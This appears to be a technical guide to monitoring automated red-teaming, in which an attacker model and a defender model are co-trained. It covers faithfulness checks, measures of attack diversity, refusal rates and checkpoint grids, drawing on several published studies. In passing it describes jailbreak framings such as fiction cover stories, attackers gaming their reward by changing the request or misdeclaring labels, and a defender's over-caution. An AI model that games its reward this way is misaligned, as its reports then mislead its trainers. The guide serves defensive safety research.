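The gradient norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of the gradient, and measures how strongly a batch pushes on the model's weights. A spike often means that a few outputs dominate the update. A value near zero can mean that training has stalled, for instance because the attacker always writes the same row of exclamation marks and the algorithm has no differing outputs to compare. Many training setups shrink large gradients to a fixed maximum before applying them, which hides spikes, so the team should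 record the norm before this step.

KL divergence and gradient norm can change before the text visibly deteriorates, but there is little evidence on how much warning they give. Their limits have to come from healthy runs of the same training recipe, because a gradient norm for one of La Malfa and colleagues' smaller adapters, with about 50 million trainable parameters, doesn't indicate the normal range for a full model with 3 billion.

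Together, these signals distinguish most of the cases that perplexity alone cannot. The table lists expected readings, which are based on the reasoning above, not on measured runs.

| What the attacker writes | Perplexity | Repetition within an attack | What else to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied gibberish | very high | low | shuffling the words hardly changes the score |
| One character repeated | close to 1 | close to 100% | maximum length, broken format |
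| Stock refusals | low | ordinary | short outputs with the same opening words |
| One template for all seeds | ordinary, with a narrow spread | ordinary | attacks that closely resemble one another |
| New, fluent attacks | somewhat raised | ordinary | rewrites that still match their seeds |

### Checking that the request survives

A well-written attack on the wrong topic can pass all the checks described so far, so whether an attack keeps the original request needs to be measured separately. The simplest way is the label comparison used for Self-RedTeam's intent bonus.

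Some examples from Liu and colleagues show how much an attacker can change the topic and still pass this check. One harmless seed asked what led to the rise of the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia. An attacker turned it into a question about which "cryptic prophecy" had triggered the country's civil war. An attacker from another checkpoint, instead of asking a question, replied that it could not provide a historically inaccurate response. Both texts are harmless, so an accurate classifier would pass them even though neither keeps the original question.

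The label check can also mark a good attack as unfaithful. A disguise is meant to make a harmful request look harmless, but if it fools the classifier, the rewrite fails the check. Self-RedTeam instructs the attacker that the classifier should still detect a harmful rewrite. The reward therefore discourages some of the stealthiest attacks, which may be the ones the defender most needs to train on.

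AdvGame uses a language model to compare the seed and the rewrite directly. The attacker's instructions include a clear test for faithfulness. For a harmful seed, an answer to the rewrite must also answer the seed, so the attacker may ask for more than the seed but not less. For a harmless seed, the test is reversed, and an answer to the seed must also answer the rewrite. The prophecy question fails this test because an ordinary account of the Khmer Rouge's rise would not name a prophecy. Paulus and colleagues do not explain why they reverse the test, but doing so plausibly stops the attacker from adding something harmful to a harmless request.

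Language models make mistakes here too, and can take shared vocabulary for shared intent or miss a request in coded language. Softened requests are especially difficult. One attack from AdvGame is a request for anonymised medical records of people in a stop-smoking campaign, supposedly for research. The word "anonymised" may have removed the harm if the seed was a request for identifiable patients' records, but the rewrite may be faithful if the seed was a request for any confidential records. A checker cannot decide without the seed, and may still miss a single word when given it. AdvGame also uses the same language model, with different instructions, for all its judging, so a weakness in that model could affect both the faithfulness check and the rest of the reward.

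A hand-labelled sample of rewrites shows how much these errors matter. Let *a* be the share of faithful rewrites that the checker passes, and *b* the share of unfaithful ones that it passes by mistake. The true share of faithful rewrites is then approximately

(share that the checker passes − b) / (a − b)

If a checker passes 95% of the rewrites it should pass and 40% of those it should fail, an overall pass rate of 62% means that only 40% of the rewrites should have passed. The checker's error rates will change as the attacker learns what it accepts, so the team needs to label new rewrites during the run.

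Perplexity can provide an extra screen for attacks that have lost the original request. The team measures each attack's perplexity twice, once with its own seed as the preceding text and once with a random seed of the same class. If the perplexity is no lower with its own seed, the attack probably has little to do with that seed. The screen will raise some false alarms, because a good disguise also makes an attack harder to predict from its seed.

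How the reward uses the check matters as much as the check's accuracy. Self-RedTeam adds a bonus or penalty based on the check, but the reward for a successful attack can outweigh it. In AdvGame, an unfaithful rewrite can never win. The attacker writes two rewrites of each seed, and if only one is faithful, that rewrite wins regardless of the defender's replies. If neither is faithful, the attacker learns nothing from that seed. The judge also compares the defender's replies with the original seed, so a harmful answer on another topic should not count as a success.

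This strictness limits what the attacker can learn when faithfulness is low. If each rewrite has an independent 40% chance of being faithful, both will be faithful for 16% of seeds, exactly one for 48% and neither for 36%. The attacker can learn which of two faithful attacks works better only from the 16%. These three shares are easy to log, and a fall in the first is an early sign that the attacker is running out of useful training data.

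### The attacker that succeeded by changing the request

The clearest recorded case of lost faithfulness is the attacker that Liu and colleagues trained alone against a fixed defender. Its faithfulness fell while its success rate stayed high. They give the figure for faithfulness as "∼60%" but don't say whether it fell to 60% or by 60%.

Either reading is bad, because half of the seeds are harmful and an attacker that ignored them and always wrote harmful prompts would still match the class 50% of the time. A faithfulness of 60% is barely above that level, and a fall of 60 percentage points would put it below. The measure also detects only changes of class. The same attacker wrote about disinformation campaigns whatever seed it received, and such a rewrite passes if the seed is harmful. The share of rewrites that kept the actual request was therefore probably even lower than the measured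 faithfulness.

The attacker can earn more reward by turning a harmless seed into a harmful request. Let *r* be the bonus for keeping the seed's class. If the attacker keeps a harmless seed harmless and the defender refuses it, the attacker gets f − h + r. If the attacker makes the seed harmful and the defender complies, the attacker gets h + f − r, which is larger whenever *h* is greater than *r*. A fixed defender never learns to resist, so the attacker can easily earn reward this way.

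Reporting faithfulness separately for harmful and harmless seeds would expose such a strategy, because the rate would drop mainly on the harmless ones. Monitoring should also include a stricter attack success rate that counts only readable, faithful attacks. If 80 of 100 attacks succeed but only 35 of those 80 pass both checks, the ordinary rate is 80% and the stricter rate is 35%. A widening gap between the two rates is a warning even if the ordinary rate stays the same.

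### The defender's answers need the same check

The judging instructions that Paulus and colleagues use for harmful seeds show how a zero-sum reward could encourage the attacker to draw gibberish from the defender. The judge scores the defender's answer from 0 to 10. A readable answer that redirects the user to safe information gets 8 to 10, and a plain refusal gets 3 to 5. Unreadable answers get 0 to 2, as do answers that carry out the harmful request. If the attacker's reward were the negative of this score, it could get as much reward for drawing out gibberish as for drawing out real instructions for causing harm, and gibberish might be easier to get.

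The AdvGame paper argues against zero-sum rewards but does not test a version of its method that differs only in having a zero-sum reward. Self-RedTeam's rewards are largely zero-sum, yet its defenders did not generally end up writing gibberish. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of how well models follow instructions, the three Qwen defenders scored as well as before training or slightly better, while a Llama defender fell from 24.7 to 21.4. Those runs included ordinary questions and answers as extra training data, which may have protected the defenders.

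The risk still justifies running the same readability checks on the defender. The scorer should read the prompt before the answer, and the team should separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, because a good defender often gives short, predictable refusals to the harmful ones. An unreadable answer should not count as a successful attack or a successful defence.

If unreadable answers become more common, the probe set helps find the cause. A defender that writes nonsense in reply to ordinary, harmless probes is itself breaking down, and going back to an earlier checkpoint may be the only remedy. If it answers the probes normally and writes nonsense only in reply to the current attacks, the attacker has probably found a way to cause the nonsense, and the reward needs to be changed so that it no longer encourages this.

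## Measuring whether attacks are becoming alike

The attacks in a batch can all be readable and faithful to their seeds yet repeat a single trick. A defender trained on them learns to resist that trick and little else. Detecting this requires comparing the attacks by their wording, openings, meaning or tactics. These comparisons can give conflicting results for the same run.

### Shared words

Self-BLEU adapts BLEU, a score that compares a machine translation with reference translations. Each attack in a set takes its turn as the translation, and all the other attacks serve as references. For *n* from 1 to 4, let pₙ be the share of the attack's *n*-grams (runs of *n* consecutive words) that also occur in at least one other attack. The attack's score is

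(p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

with a reduction if the attack is shorter than the references. (The full definition also limits the credit for repeating an *n*-gram.) Self-BLEU is the average over all attacks. It is close to 0 if they share no wording and 1 if they are copies. Adding attacks to the set raises the score, because each one is another place to find a match, so a reading from eight attacks is not comparable with one from 200.

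In the follow-up study, Tava instead compared attacks in pairs. The distance between two attacks is one minus the fraction of their combined distinct three-word sequences that occur in both. A shared opening barely changes this distance. Two 55-word attacks contain 53 such sequences each. If they begin with the same four words and share nothing else, they have two of 104 distinct sequences in common, and their distance is 0.98 instead of 1. An attacker could start every attack identically and tell the same kind of story in new words each time, and the distance would stay near its maximum.

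The percentage of attacks that start with the most common four-word opening is better at catching this. It needs no extra model, so a team can log it at every step. It misses templates that begin in varied ways, and it can raise a false alarm if many attacks share a stock opening but then differ.

### Distance in meaning

An encoder is a model that turns a text into a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine distance between two attacks is one minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors. The mean pairwise embedding distance is the average of this distance over many pairs of attacks.

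The choice of pairs matters. Attacks on different requests differ partly because the requests do, while attacks on the same request share a topic, so their distance mostly reflects framing and wording. Tava compares the eight attacks written for each held-out request, which make 28 pairs, and reports a ratio:

diversity retained after update *u* = Σ d_b(u) / Σ d_b(0)

Here d_b(u) is the mean distance between the attacks on request *b* after update *u*, and d_b(0) is the same for the untrained attacker. The sums cover the requests with at least two usable attacks both before training and after update *u*. In one run of the first study, the average distance fell from 0.228 to 0.137, so the attacker retained 0.60 of its starting diversity.

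Raw distances are hard to compare across studies because the encoder, the requests and the attacker's instructions can all affect them. Bullwinkel and colleagues measured a distance of 0.30 for attackers they consider collapsed, while Tava's untrained attackers had distances between 0.21 and 0.24.

A high ratio can also be misleading, because gibberish and off-topic attacks differ widely from one another. In the first study, diversity rose to 1.66 times its starting value in one run after two updates. Tava excluded invalid attacks but did not check whether the rest still made the original request, so some of that rise could come from attacks that had drifted away from it. It is safer to compute diversity only over readable attacks that keep the original request, and to report how many there were.

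### Counting tactics

A third approach is to label each attack with its tactic, such as role play or a fictional setting, and measure how evenly the attacks are spread over the labels. If *p* is the share of attacks with a given label, the entropy is H = −Σ p ln p, and exp(H) is the effective number of tactics. For an attacker that uses five tactics equally often, exp(H) is 5.

Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o sort attacks into 35 tactics. The attacker that they trained alone against a fixed defender used a single tactic for 86.3% of its attacks. Suppose the other 13.7% were spread evenly over six tactics, with about 2.28% each. Then

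H = −0.863 × ln 0.863 − 0.137 × ln 0.0228 ≈ 0.127 + 0.518 = 0.645

and exp(0.645) is about 1.9. Liu and colleagues also report 1.9 effective strategies for this attacker, compared with 4.6 for the co-trained one, which used no tactic for more than 30% of its attacks.

The paper's main text gives the two counts without a formula, but they are very probably based on entropy. When one tactic has 86.3% of the attacks, the exponential of the entropy could be anywhere from 1.5 to 2.4, depending on how the remaining attacks are divided. An even split of the remaining attacks over six tactics would give the reported 1.9, but so would other splits. The usual alternative, the inverse Simpson index (1/Σp²), cannot exceed 1.34 in this case.

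That value is also close to the lowest an imperfect labeller would give. If every attack used the same tactic and the labeller spread 10% of them across six wrong categories, the effective number would be about 1.7.

Tactic labels are coarse, and attacks can become alike within each tactic. Tava used seven tactic descriptions in the first study. By the last update, 79% of the successful attacks in one run presented the request as a hypothetical or a piece of fiction, and the effective number of tactics was about 2. Another run ended with an effective number of about 4, with four tactics in regular use at 32%, 30%, 19% and 17%. Yet the two runs retained almost the same embedding diversity, 0.64 and 0.62.

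The follow-up explains how this can happen. In one of the earlier runs, Tava found that the mix of tactics became more even during training, while the distance between attacks with the same tactic and the same request fell from 0.208 to 0.130. The attacker had kept its range of tactics and was writing increasingly similar text for each. (The labels came from the same encoder as the distances, so they are not an independent check.)

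### Where to put a threshold for collapse

*DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) defines strategy collapse using the entropy of tactics. It sorts attacks into 120 cells, one for each combination of 12 kinds of harm and 10 attack styles, and divides the entropy by its maximum, ln 120 or 4.79. An attacker has collapsed if this ratio is below a threshold and a few cells hold most of the attacks. The definition allows any threshold between 0 and 1, so a team has to pick one.

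Entropy over the whole grid partly reflects the choice of seeds, because the kind of harm largely depends on the seed. If the seeds are spread evenly over the 12 kinds, an attacker that uses one style for everything still has an entropy of ln 12, or 52% of the maximum. A threshold of 0.5 would therefore miss a complete loss of variety in style. Computing the entropy over the ten styles alone avoids the problem.

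The DACE results show how much the choice of measure matters. The DACE attacker earns extra reward for attacks in rarely used cells. Over the last 15 training steps, it used 106 of the 120 cells, while the attacker from Wen and colleagues' MAGIC used 55. Their entropies were nearly equal, at 3.46 and 3.38 (72% and 71% of the maximum), or about 32 and 29 effective cells, so most of the additional cells must have held very few attacks. The average embedding similarity also barely differed (0.326 against 0.331), though DACE had a better Self-BLEU score (0.434 against 0.500, where lower means more varied).

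The two attackers' labels also came from different procedures. DACE's attacker declares the cell of each attack, while Yu and colleagues labelled the MAGIC attacks afterwards. When declared labels affect the reward, an attacker can get a higher reward by declaring a new cell without writing a new kind of attack. Yu and colleagues audited the declared labels for this reason. Any team that rewards diversity should measure it with labels that don't affect the reward.

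### Tava's three runs

The follow-up study is the most detailed record of attacks becoming alike. Tava ran ordinary co-training, a version with a frozen defender, and co-training with the attacker's learning rate halved. Each version ran once for 24 iterations, with one attacker update per iteration, and all three used the same random seed. In the two co-trained versions, the defender was scheduled to update after every second iteration. The attacker's reward depended only on whether the attack succeeded, with no bonus for variety.

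| | Co-trained | Frozen defender | Half learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity retained at iteration 12 | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
| Diversity retained at iteration 24 | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
| The same, adjusted for attack length | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| First iteration below 0.75 | 16 | 10 | 19 |
| Attacks beating the starting defender, iteration 12 | 50% | 61% | 16% |
| Attacks beating the starting defender, iteration 24 | 84% | 67% | 53% |
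| Share of the commonest opening, iterations 21–24 | 83–88% | 80–92% | 62–77% |

Training the defender seems to have delayed the loss of attack diversity by about six iterations without preventing it. An experiment that stopped at iteration 12 would have suggested that training the defender protects diversity, but by iteration 24 the advantage had almost gone. The remaining difference was 0.033, with a 95% interval that included zero.

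The half-rate run appears to have kept its diversity at iteration 12, but few of its attacks worked yet. It is fairer to compare checkpoints where 40% to 50% of attacks succeeded. At those checkpoints, the average diversity retained was 0.93 with co-training, 0.75 at half the learning rate and 0.68 with the frozen defender. Each average comes from only one to four checkpoints. Once success passed 70%, the co-trained and frozen runs were close again, at 0.55 and 0.51. Plotting diversity against attack success as well as over time is therefore worthwhile, because an attacker that learns slowly can otherwise look diverse.

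### What moved first

In the co-trained run, success rose well before diversity fell. At iteration 8, the attacker beat the starting defender within eight tries on 92% of the held-out requests, up from 23% before training, and its attacks were slightly more varied than at the start (diversity 1.105). Over iterations 7 to 11, the most common opening began 7% to 16% of the training attacks. Diversity fell below 0.75 at iteration 16, and by the last four iterations one opening began more than four fifths of the attacks.

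The three-word distance did not reflect any of this. It was 0.95 at iteration 1 and stayed between 2% below and 4% above that value in every run. The 55-word example shows why. If the share of attacks with a particular opening rises from 10% to 85%, the share of pairs in which both attacks have it rises from about 1% to 72%, but the average distance falls by only about 0.014.

One opening won so completely because GRPO, which Tava also used, gives a negative advantage to attacks that do even slightly worse than their group's average. Late in the co-trained run, attacks that began with this opening succeeded 62% of the time and the others 52%, so the others tended to get negative advantages, even though an attack that works half the time is still very useful for finding weaknesses. Over iterations 9 to 14, Tava recorded positive average advantages for attacks with the common opening. Later,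 the averages for these attacks were near zero, and over iterations 17 to 21 the other attacks averaged between −0.12 and −0.18.

The records of the three earlier runs suggest that lone successes, which receive especially large advantages, do not fully explain the fall in diversity. Groups with exactly one success supplied 45% to 66% of the positive advantage in the first three updates and only 2% to 8% in the last three, yet diversity continued to fall. The evidence for two other possible causes was also weak. The random selection of attacks for each update left the mix of tactics almost unchanged, and the half-rate run lost diversity without any very large update.

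However, attack success does not always rise before diversity falls. At the check after update 8 in the first study's second run, the attacker's first attempt succeeded on only one of the 26 held-out requests, but diversity had already dropped to 0.84, with an interval entirely below 1. Tava also found strong negative correlations between diversity and first-attempt success, from −0.84 to −0.91. But diversity was about as strongly correlated with the update number, so these correlations mostly reflect two trends over the same period.

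In the co-trained run, the attacker at iteration 8 could already succeed on nearly all the held-out requests within eight tries and had lost no diversity. A team that keeps only the final attacker would lose this more varied one.

### Are narrow successes a warning?

Successful attacks were more alike than attacks in general from the first iteration. Tava divided the mean distance between successful attacks by the mean distance between all usable attacks on the same requests. If success were unrelated to an attack's content, this ratio would average about 1. It was between 0.70 and 0.93 throughout the three runs, and below 1 in all 72 updates of the earlier runs.

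The ratio behaves more like a constant than an early warning. Between the first three updates and the last three, it rose in the earlier runs from 0.73 to 0.80, 0.77 to 0.87, and 0.87 to 0.92, while overall diversity fell. It also does not identify the runs that narrow fastest. Diversity fell soonest with the frozen defender, yet that run's ratio over the first 12 iterations was 0.79 to 0.92, closer to 1 than the co-trained run's 0.70 to 0.82.

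There is also no comparison with a run that kept its diversity. Such a run would probably have a ratio below 1 too, since some kinds of attack work better than others against almost any defender. An alarm on this ratio would have gone off at the first iteration of every run. The ratio is more useful for helping to explain why diversity falls, because it shows that the reward keeps selecting from a narrower set of attacks than the attacker produces.

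A related and possibly more informative measurement is whether an attack is more likely to succeed when a similar earlier attack did. For each new attack, Tava found the most similar attack on the same request from the previous iteration. Over iterations 2 to 12, if that earlier attack had succeeded, the new one was 13 to 14 percentage points more likely to succeed. A defender that learned to block successful patterns should shrink this advantage after each update. In these runs, the advantage was not clearly different just after a defender update. Each update used at most 96 training pairs and about 12 optimizer steps, so these defenders may have learned too little at a time to force the attacker to change.

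### How much is length, and how much is noise?

Longer attacks tend to have embeddings that are closer together. For the untrained attackers in the first study, the mean distance was 0.24 to 0.26 for the shortest third of pairs and 0.20 to 0.21 for the longest third. In the follow-up, the average attack grew from 221 characters to between 311 and 418, so the added length alone would have caused some of the measured narrowing.

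To adjust for this, Tava compared trained and untrained attacks only within bands of similar length. In the first study, this raised the final values from 0.61–0.63 to 0.68–0.72. In the follow-up, it removed roughly half of the decline in the half-rate run and much less of the decline with the frozen defender.

The length adjustment is not very reliable. It raised the co-trained run's final value by 0.13 on one bank of attacks and by 0.02 on another bank from the same attacker. Most late attacks fall into the longest band, which has no upper limit, so length still varies a lot within it. The adjustment may also remove real narrowing. If attacks have grown longer because they all contain the same long cover story, the extra length is part of the narrowing. It is therefore safest to report both the adjusted and unadjusted values.

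Differences between runs are a bigger problem. The co-trained and frozen runs had identical settings for the first two iterations, because the first defender update came after that. But at iteration 2, one had a diversity of 0.915 and the other 1.074, and their intervals did not overlap. Those intervals reflect only the choice of held-out requests, not how much a repeat run would differ.

This weakens the case that freezing the defender speeds up narrowing. At iteration 12, the four runs with a trained defender, including the three earlier ones, had retained 0.70, 0.76, 0.70 and 0.891, while the frozen run had retained 0.496. If runs vary normally around their mean, another run with a trained defender would land at least as far from the average as the frozen run did about 8% of the time. With only one frozen run to compare, this is only suggestive evidence that freezing the defender has an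 effect.

The narrowing itself is much better supported. In all six runs, even the length-adjusted value at the last checkpoint was below 1, as was its whole interval. In the first study, the decline appeared in at least 22 of the 25 comparable requests in each run, and the share of near-duplicates rose from at most 4.5% to between 13% and 21%. All of this evidence comes from one pair of models, one encoder, one judge and requests from one benchmark.

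### Does co-training keep attacks diverse?

Published results conflict on whether co-training preserves attack diversity. Liu and colleagues report that co-training sustains diversity throughout training, while an attacker trained alone steadily loses it. Their co-trained attacks were 17.8% more diverse in meaning. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that co-training with GRPO tends to collapse attack diversity, and suggest that this is why their defender remained weak against DAN, a collection of older jailbreaks. Tava's runs suggest that co-training delays the loss of diversity without preventing it.

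Bullwinkel and colleagues took their diversity figures from attackers trained alone against a fixed GPT-4.1, and they give no figure for an untrained attacker. Their results therefore provide little evidence about co-training, which leaves a conflict between the measurements of Liu and colleagues and those of Tava.

Run length could explain some of the difference between the two results. Halfway through training, Tava's co-trained and frozen runs showed the same contrast that Liu and colleagues found, but it later disappeared. Liu and colleagues trained for 200 steps, and longer runs might have narrowed too. But steps in the two systems differ too much to tell whether 200 is early or late.

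The defender's strength seems to be a more important difference. Self-RedTeam's defender learns at every step, so its attacker's success declines. In Tava's co-trained run, more than half of the live attacks still beat the current defender at the end. Training doesn't push an attacker away from a template that keeps working. If this explanation is right, larger defender updates in Tava's setup should keep the attacks more diverse, but nobody has tested this yet.

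The rewards differ as well. Self-RedTeam's attacker also rewrites harmless seeds and can win by provoking a refusal, which probably requires other kinds of attack. Its normalisation is batch-wide, so attacks on the same request do not compete directly with each other. Bullwinkel and colleagues' attacker, by contrast, receives a prompt describing a strategy and earns part of its reward for following it, which discourages other strategies whatever the defender does.

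Self-RedTeam's attacker and defender share weights, which may also affect how varied the attacks are, because every defender update changes the attacker too. These changes could preserve variety or merely disturb the attacks, and no experiment separates the two possibilities.

Differences in measurement probably explain less. Liu and colleagues appear to compare attacks written for different seeds, which could miss an attacker that writes nearly the same text every time it sees a given seed. But in Tava's co-trained run, the distance between attacks on different requests also fell, from 0.232 to 0.136, so a measure of that kind would have shown the decline.

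Co-training alone does not guarantee diverse attacks. In an ablation by Liu and colleagues, co-training without private reasoning produced the least diverse attacks of all their variants, less diverse than those from the attacker trained alone. Tava describes no private reasoning step for the attacker, which may be another reason the outcomes differed. A team therefore needs to measure diversity in its own setup.

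### More random wording does not bring new tactics

An obvious remedy is to make the attacker's output less predictable. Token entropy measures how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested two methods of keeping token entropy high. One adds a bonus to the training objective when the entropy of an attack's first five tokens falls too low. The other, called OPEFO, rescales each token's contribution to the training update so that increases and decreases in entropy cancel out. The researchers trained each attacker for 200 steps and sampled eight attacks per test request.

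| | No remedy | Entropy bonus | OPEFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy at the end | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| Attack success rate | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |
| Self-BLEU (lower is more diverse) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Mean embedding distance | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

The bonus improved both diversity measures slightly and lowered attack success by about ten points. The samples were less encouraging than the measures. Both without a remedy and with OPEFO, the attacker almost always presented the request as research for a thriller or crime novel. With the bonus, it also used documentaries, screenplays and training courses, but it still hid the request in a harmless fictional or professional setting. A bonus 1.5 times as large made the entropy explode and the text incoherent.

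Token entropy is a poor guide to tactics because the choice of tactic contributes so little to it. At 1.02 nats per token (a nat is the unit of entropy with natural logarithms), a 100-token attack has about 100 nats of entropy. A free choice among 35 tactics would account for at most ln 35, or 3.6 nats. An attacker could drop 34 of the 35 tactics and keep the same token entropy by varying its wording slightly more. Token entropy is still worth logging as a sign of unstable training, but a steady value is no evidence that the attacks remain diverse.

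### Which measures to log

Developers can log the most common opening at every step and measure embedding distance, within and between requests, at every small probe. Tactic labels take more work, so developers can leave them for the full readings. A language model or people should assign these labels, because labels based on the encoder used for the distances would miss the same differences. Every reading must use the same number of attacks per request.

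If diversity rises before it falls, the ratio to the starting attacker can be slow to show the decline. In the co-trained run, the ratio peaked at 1.138 at iteration 7 and was down to 0.891 by iteration 12, which is 22% below the peak but only 11% below the start. Measuring from the peak shows a decline earlier but causes more false alarms, because the highest of several noisy readings is usually a little too high.

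When the measures disagree, the pattern of disagreement helps narrow down the cause. The interpretations of these patterns follow from how the measures work, and only some of the patterns have appeared in published runs.

| Commonest opening | Distance within requests | Effective tactics | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| rising | falling | falling | one template is taking over |
| steady | falling | steady | attacks are becoming alike within each tactic |
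| rising | steady | steady | a stock opening followed by varied attacks |
| steady | rising | rising | new tactics, or attacks that no longer keep the request |
| steady | steady | falling | one tactic in many different wordings |

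## Telling a strong defender from a weak attacker

A falling attack success rate is good news if the defender has learned to resist attacks, but the rate also falls if the attacker stops writing real attacks or keeps repeating ones the defender has already learned to block.

Results from Yu and colleagues show signs of all three. They took attackers from DACE and MAGIC at two points in training and had each rewrite 600 harmful requests. GPT-4o judged the answers from the trained defenders, the original Qwen2.5-7B (the starting point of MAGIC's defender), and three other models.

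| Attacker | Success against the trained defender | Against the original Qwen | Average over Qwen and three other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 10.5% (MAGIC's), 10.3% (DACE's) | 37.3% | 33.5% |
| MAGIC, step 150 | 7.7% | 54.5% | 43.9% |
| MAGIC, step 300 | 3.8% | 25.8% | 14.3% |
| DACE, step 150 | 4.5% | 81.2% | 63.5% |
| DACE, step 300 | 5.3% | 86.7% | 67.7% |

At step 300, the MAGIC and DACE attackers both rarely beat their own defenders. But MAGIC's attacker had become weaker than an untrained one against every other model, while DACE's had become much stronger. MAGIC's defender had improved, since the untrained attacker succeeded 37.3% of the time against the original Qwen and only 10.5% against the trained defender. So the 3.8% success rate of MAGIC's attacker against its own defender reflects both a better defender and a worse attacker.

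DACE's 5.3% comes mostly from a strong defender, as Yu and colleagues interpret it. But the untrained attacker beat the same defender about twice as often as the trained attacker did, so better attacks were available. The trained attacker kept using a style of attack that its defender had learned to block.

The table doesn't show why MAGIC's attacker declined. It may have started refusing, softened its requests or written worse attacks. Wen and colleagues stopped their own MAGIC training at step 200 of a planned 300, so their published models may not have reached this state.

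### Fixed opponents

When the attacker's success rate falls, the first check is the current attacker's score against the frozen starting defender. A lower score there may not mean the attacker is weaker, so the team should also test it against one or two unrelated models. MAGIC's attacker got worse against all four models between steps 150 and 300, so it had become weaker in general.

The unmodified seed requests are a useful baseline. If an attacker succeeds less often than these requests do, its rewriting is making them less effective. This happens even with well-known attacks. In Wen and colleagues' tests of an ordinary Llama model, GCG succeeded on 20.6% of HarmBench requests, while the unmodified requests succeeded on 26.7%.

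Next, the current defender should face attacks saved from earlier attackers and a set of attacks from outside the run. The saved attacks show whether the defender has forgotten how to resist old attacks, and the outside set shows whether the defence extends beyond the kinds of attack its training attacker produces. When Yu and colleagues tested DACE's attackers on HarmBench against defenders from the same stage of training, at most 3.4% of attacks succeeded. Against their finished Qwen defender, PAIR succeeded on 17.8% of HarmBench requests, and AutoDAN-Turbo, which builds up a library of attack strategies, on 42.8%. A multi-turn method succeeded on 79.1%, counting a request as a success if any of ten strategies worked. These methods get several attempts at each request, which explains part of the gap, but a 3% success rate in training is still weak evidence of how the defender will do against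 attacks from outside the run.

### Attackers that refuse to attack

The third check is to count how often the attacker refuses. Paulus and colleagues report that the safety-trained Llama-3.1-8B refuses to write attacks, so they used a version with its refusal behaviour removed for their Llama experiments. They also warn that sharing weights between the attacker and defender can encourage attackers to refuse. This is plausible because training the defender to refuse harmful text changes the same weights the attacker uses to write attacks.

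An attack success rate over all outputs mixes two quantities:

overall success = (1 − attacker's refusal rate) × success rate of real attacks

Suppose the attacker refuses 10% of the time and 44% of its real attacks succeed, for an overall success rate of about 40%. If its refusal rate rises to 60% and its real attacks work as well as before, the overall rate falls to about 18%, even though the defender hasn't changed. Logging the refusal rate and the success rate of real attacks separately makes it clear that the drop came from refusals.

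A refusal classifier can count the attacker's refusals if it gets the attacker's instructions as the prompt and the attacker's output as the response. It will miss attackers that answer the request themselves or soften it until it is harmless, so the faithfulness check has to run as well.

Training against a weak attacker can also produce a defender that looks safer. In one ablation, Wen and colleagues used the base Qwen model as the attacker, with no dedicated attack training. WildJailbreak attacks succeeded against the resulting defender 8.0% of the time, compared with 19.8% for the defender trained with the full method. But the ablation's defender also answered fewer harmless prompts that looked suspicious (87.6% against 96.8%), so some of its apparent safety was probably over-caution. A low success rate on an outside attack set therefore doesn't prove that the defender trained against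 a strong attacker.

### A grid of saved checkpoints

Cross-play means testing an attacker against defenders it did not train with. A checkpoint grid does this within one training run. Each row is a saved attacker, each column is a saved defender, and each cell gives the attacker's success rate against that defender. All cells should use the same held-out requests, judge and sampling settings.

The numbers below are invented. In each of the four runs, the attacker's success rate against the defender from the same step is 40%, then 20%, then 10%, so the live curves would look identical.

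| Invented run | Attacker saved at | Defender at step 0 | Defender at step 100 | Defender at step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both improve | step 0 | 40% | 10% | 3% |
| | step 100 | 60% | 20% | 6% |
| | step 200 | 75% | 35% | 10% |
| Attacker weakens | step 0 | 40% | 38% | 37% |
| | step 100 | 21% | 20% | 19% |
| | step 200 | 11% | 10% | 10% |
| Attacker stalls | step 0 | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| | step 100 | 40% | 20% | 10% |
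| | step 200 | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| Defender forgets | step 0 | 40% | 15% | 45% |
| | step 100 | 55% | 20% | 35% |
| | step 200 | 60% | 45% | 10% |

Reading down a column shows how the attacker changes against a fixed defender, and reading along a row shows how the defender changes against a fixed attacker. When both improve, attack success rises down each column and falls along each row. When the attacker weakens, the rows are almost flat because the defender has barely learned anything. If the attacker stalls and keeps sending attacks that the defender has already learned to block, the rows are identical.

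In the run where the defender forgets, the final defender handles the final attacker well but loses to the step-0 attacker 45% of the time. By step 100, the defender's loss rate against the step-0 attacker had fallen to 15%.

A full grid with ten checkpoints of each model and 200 requests needs 2,000 attacks, one per request from each attacker, and 20,000 defender answers, each of which must be judged. The first and last rows, the first and last columns and the diagonal are enough to show most of these patterns, and they make up only 44 of the 100 cells.

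Yu and colleagues report a grid for DACE in which attack success rises with later attackers and falls with later defenders, as it should when both improve. When the attacker and defender came from the same round, attacks succeeded 1.56% to 3.44% of the time. These rates match 5 and 11 successes out of 320, the number of HarmBench requests in Wen and colleagues' grid for MAGIC. If the DACE grid used the same set, a few different answers could change which of two neighbouring cells is higher. The results against outside models are much stronger evidence that DACE's attacker improved.

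Wen and colleagues conclude from their grid that MAGIC's attacker improves early, that the defender adapts quickly, and that the game then settles into an equilibrium. A plateau in the grid doesn't establish that. At an equilibrium, no other attacker should do better against MAGIC's final defender, but AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded against it on 54.7% of HarmBench requests. The comparison isn't exact, because AutoDAN-Turbo makes many attempts and doesn't have to score well on MAGIC's reward. A fairer test would freeze the final defender and train a new attacker against it with the original reward. If the new attacker soon does much better than the old one, then the old attacker was stuck.

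### When the attacker has nothing to learn from

An attacker can get stuck because its attacks almost never succeed. In GRPO, a group of attacks that all earn the same reward gives no learning signal. If each of *n* attacks on a request succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that all of them succeed or all of them fail is

pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ

| Success probability | Groups of 4 | Groups of 16 | Groups of 64 |
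|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | below 0.01% | below 0.01% |
| 20% | 41% | 2.8% | below 0.01% |
| 5% | 81% | 44% | 3.8% |
| 1% | 96% | 85% | 53% |

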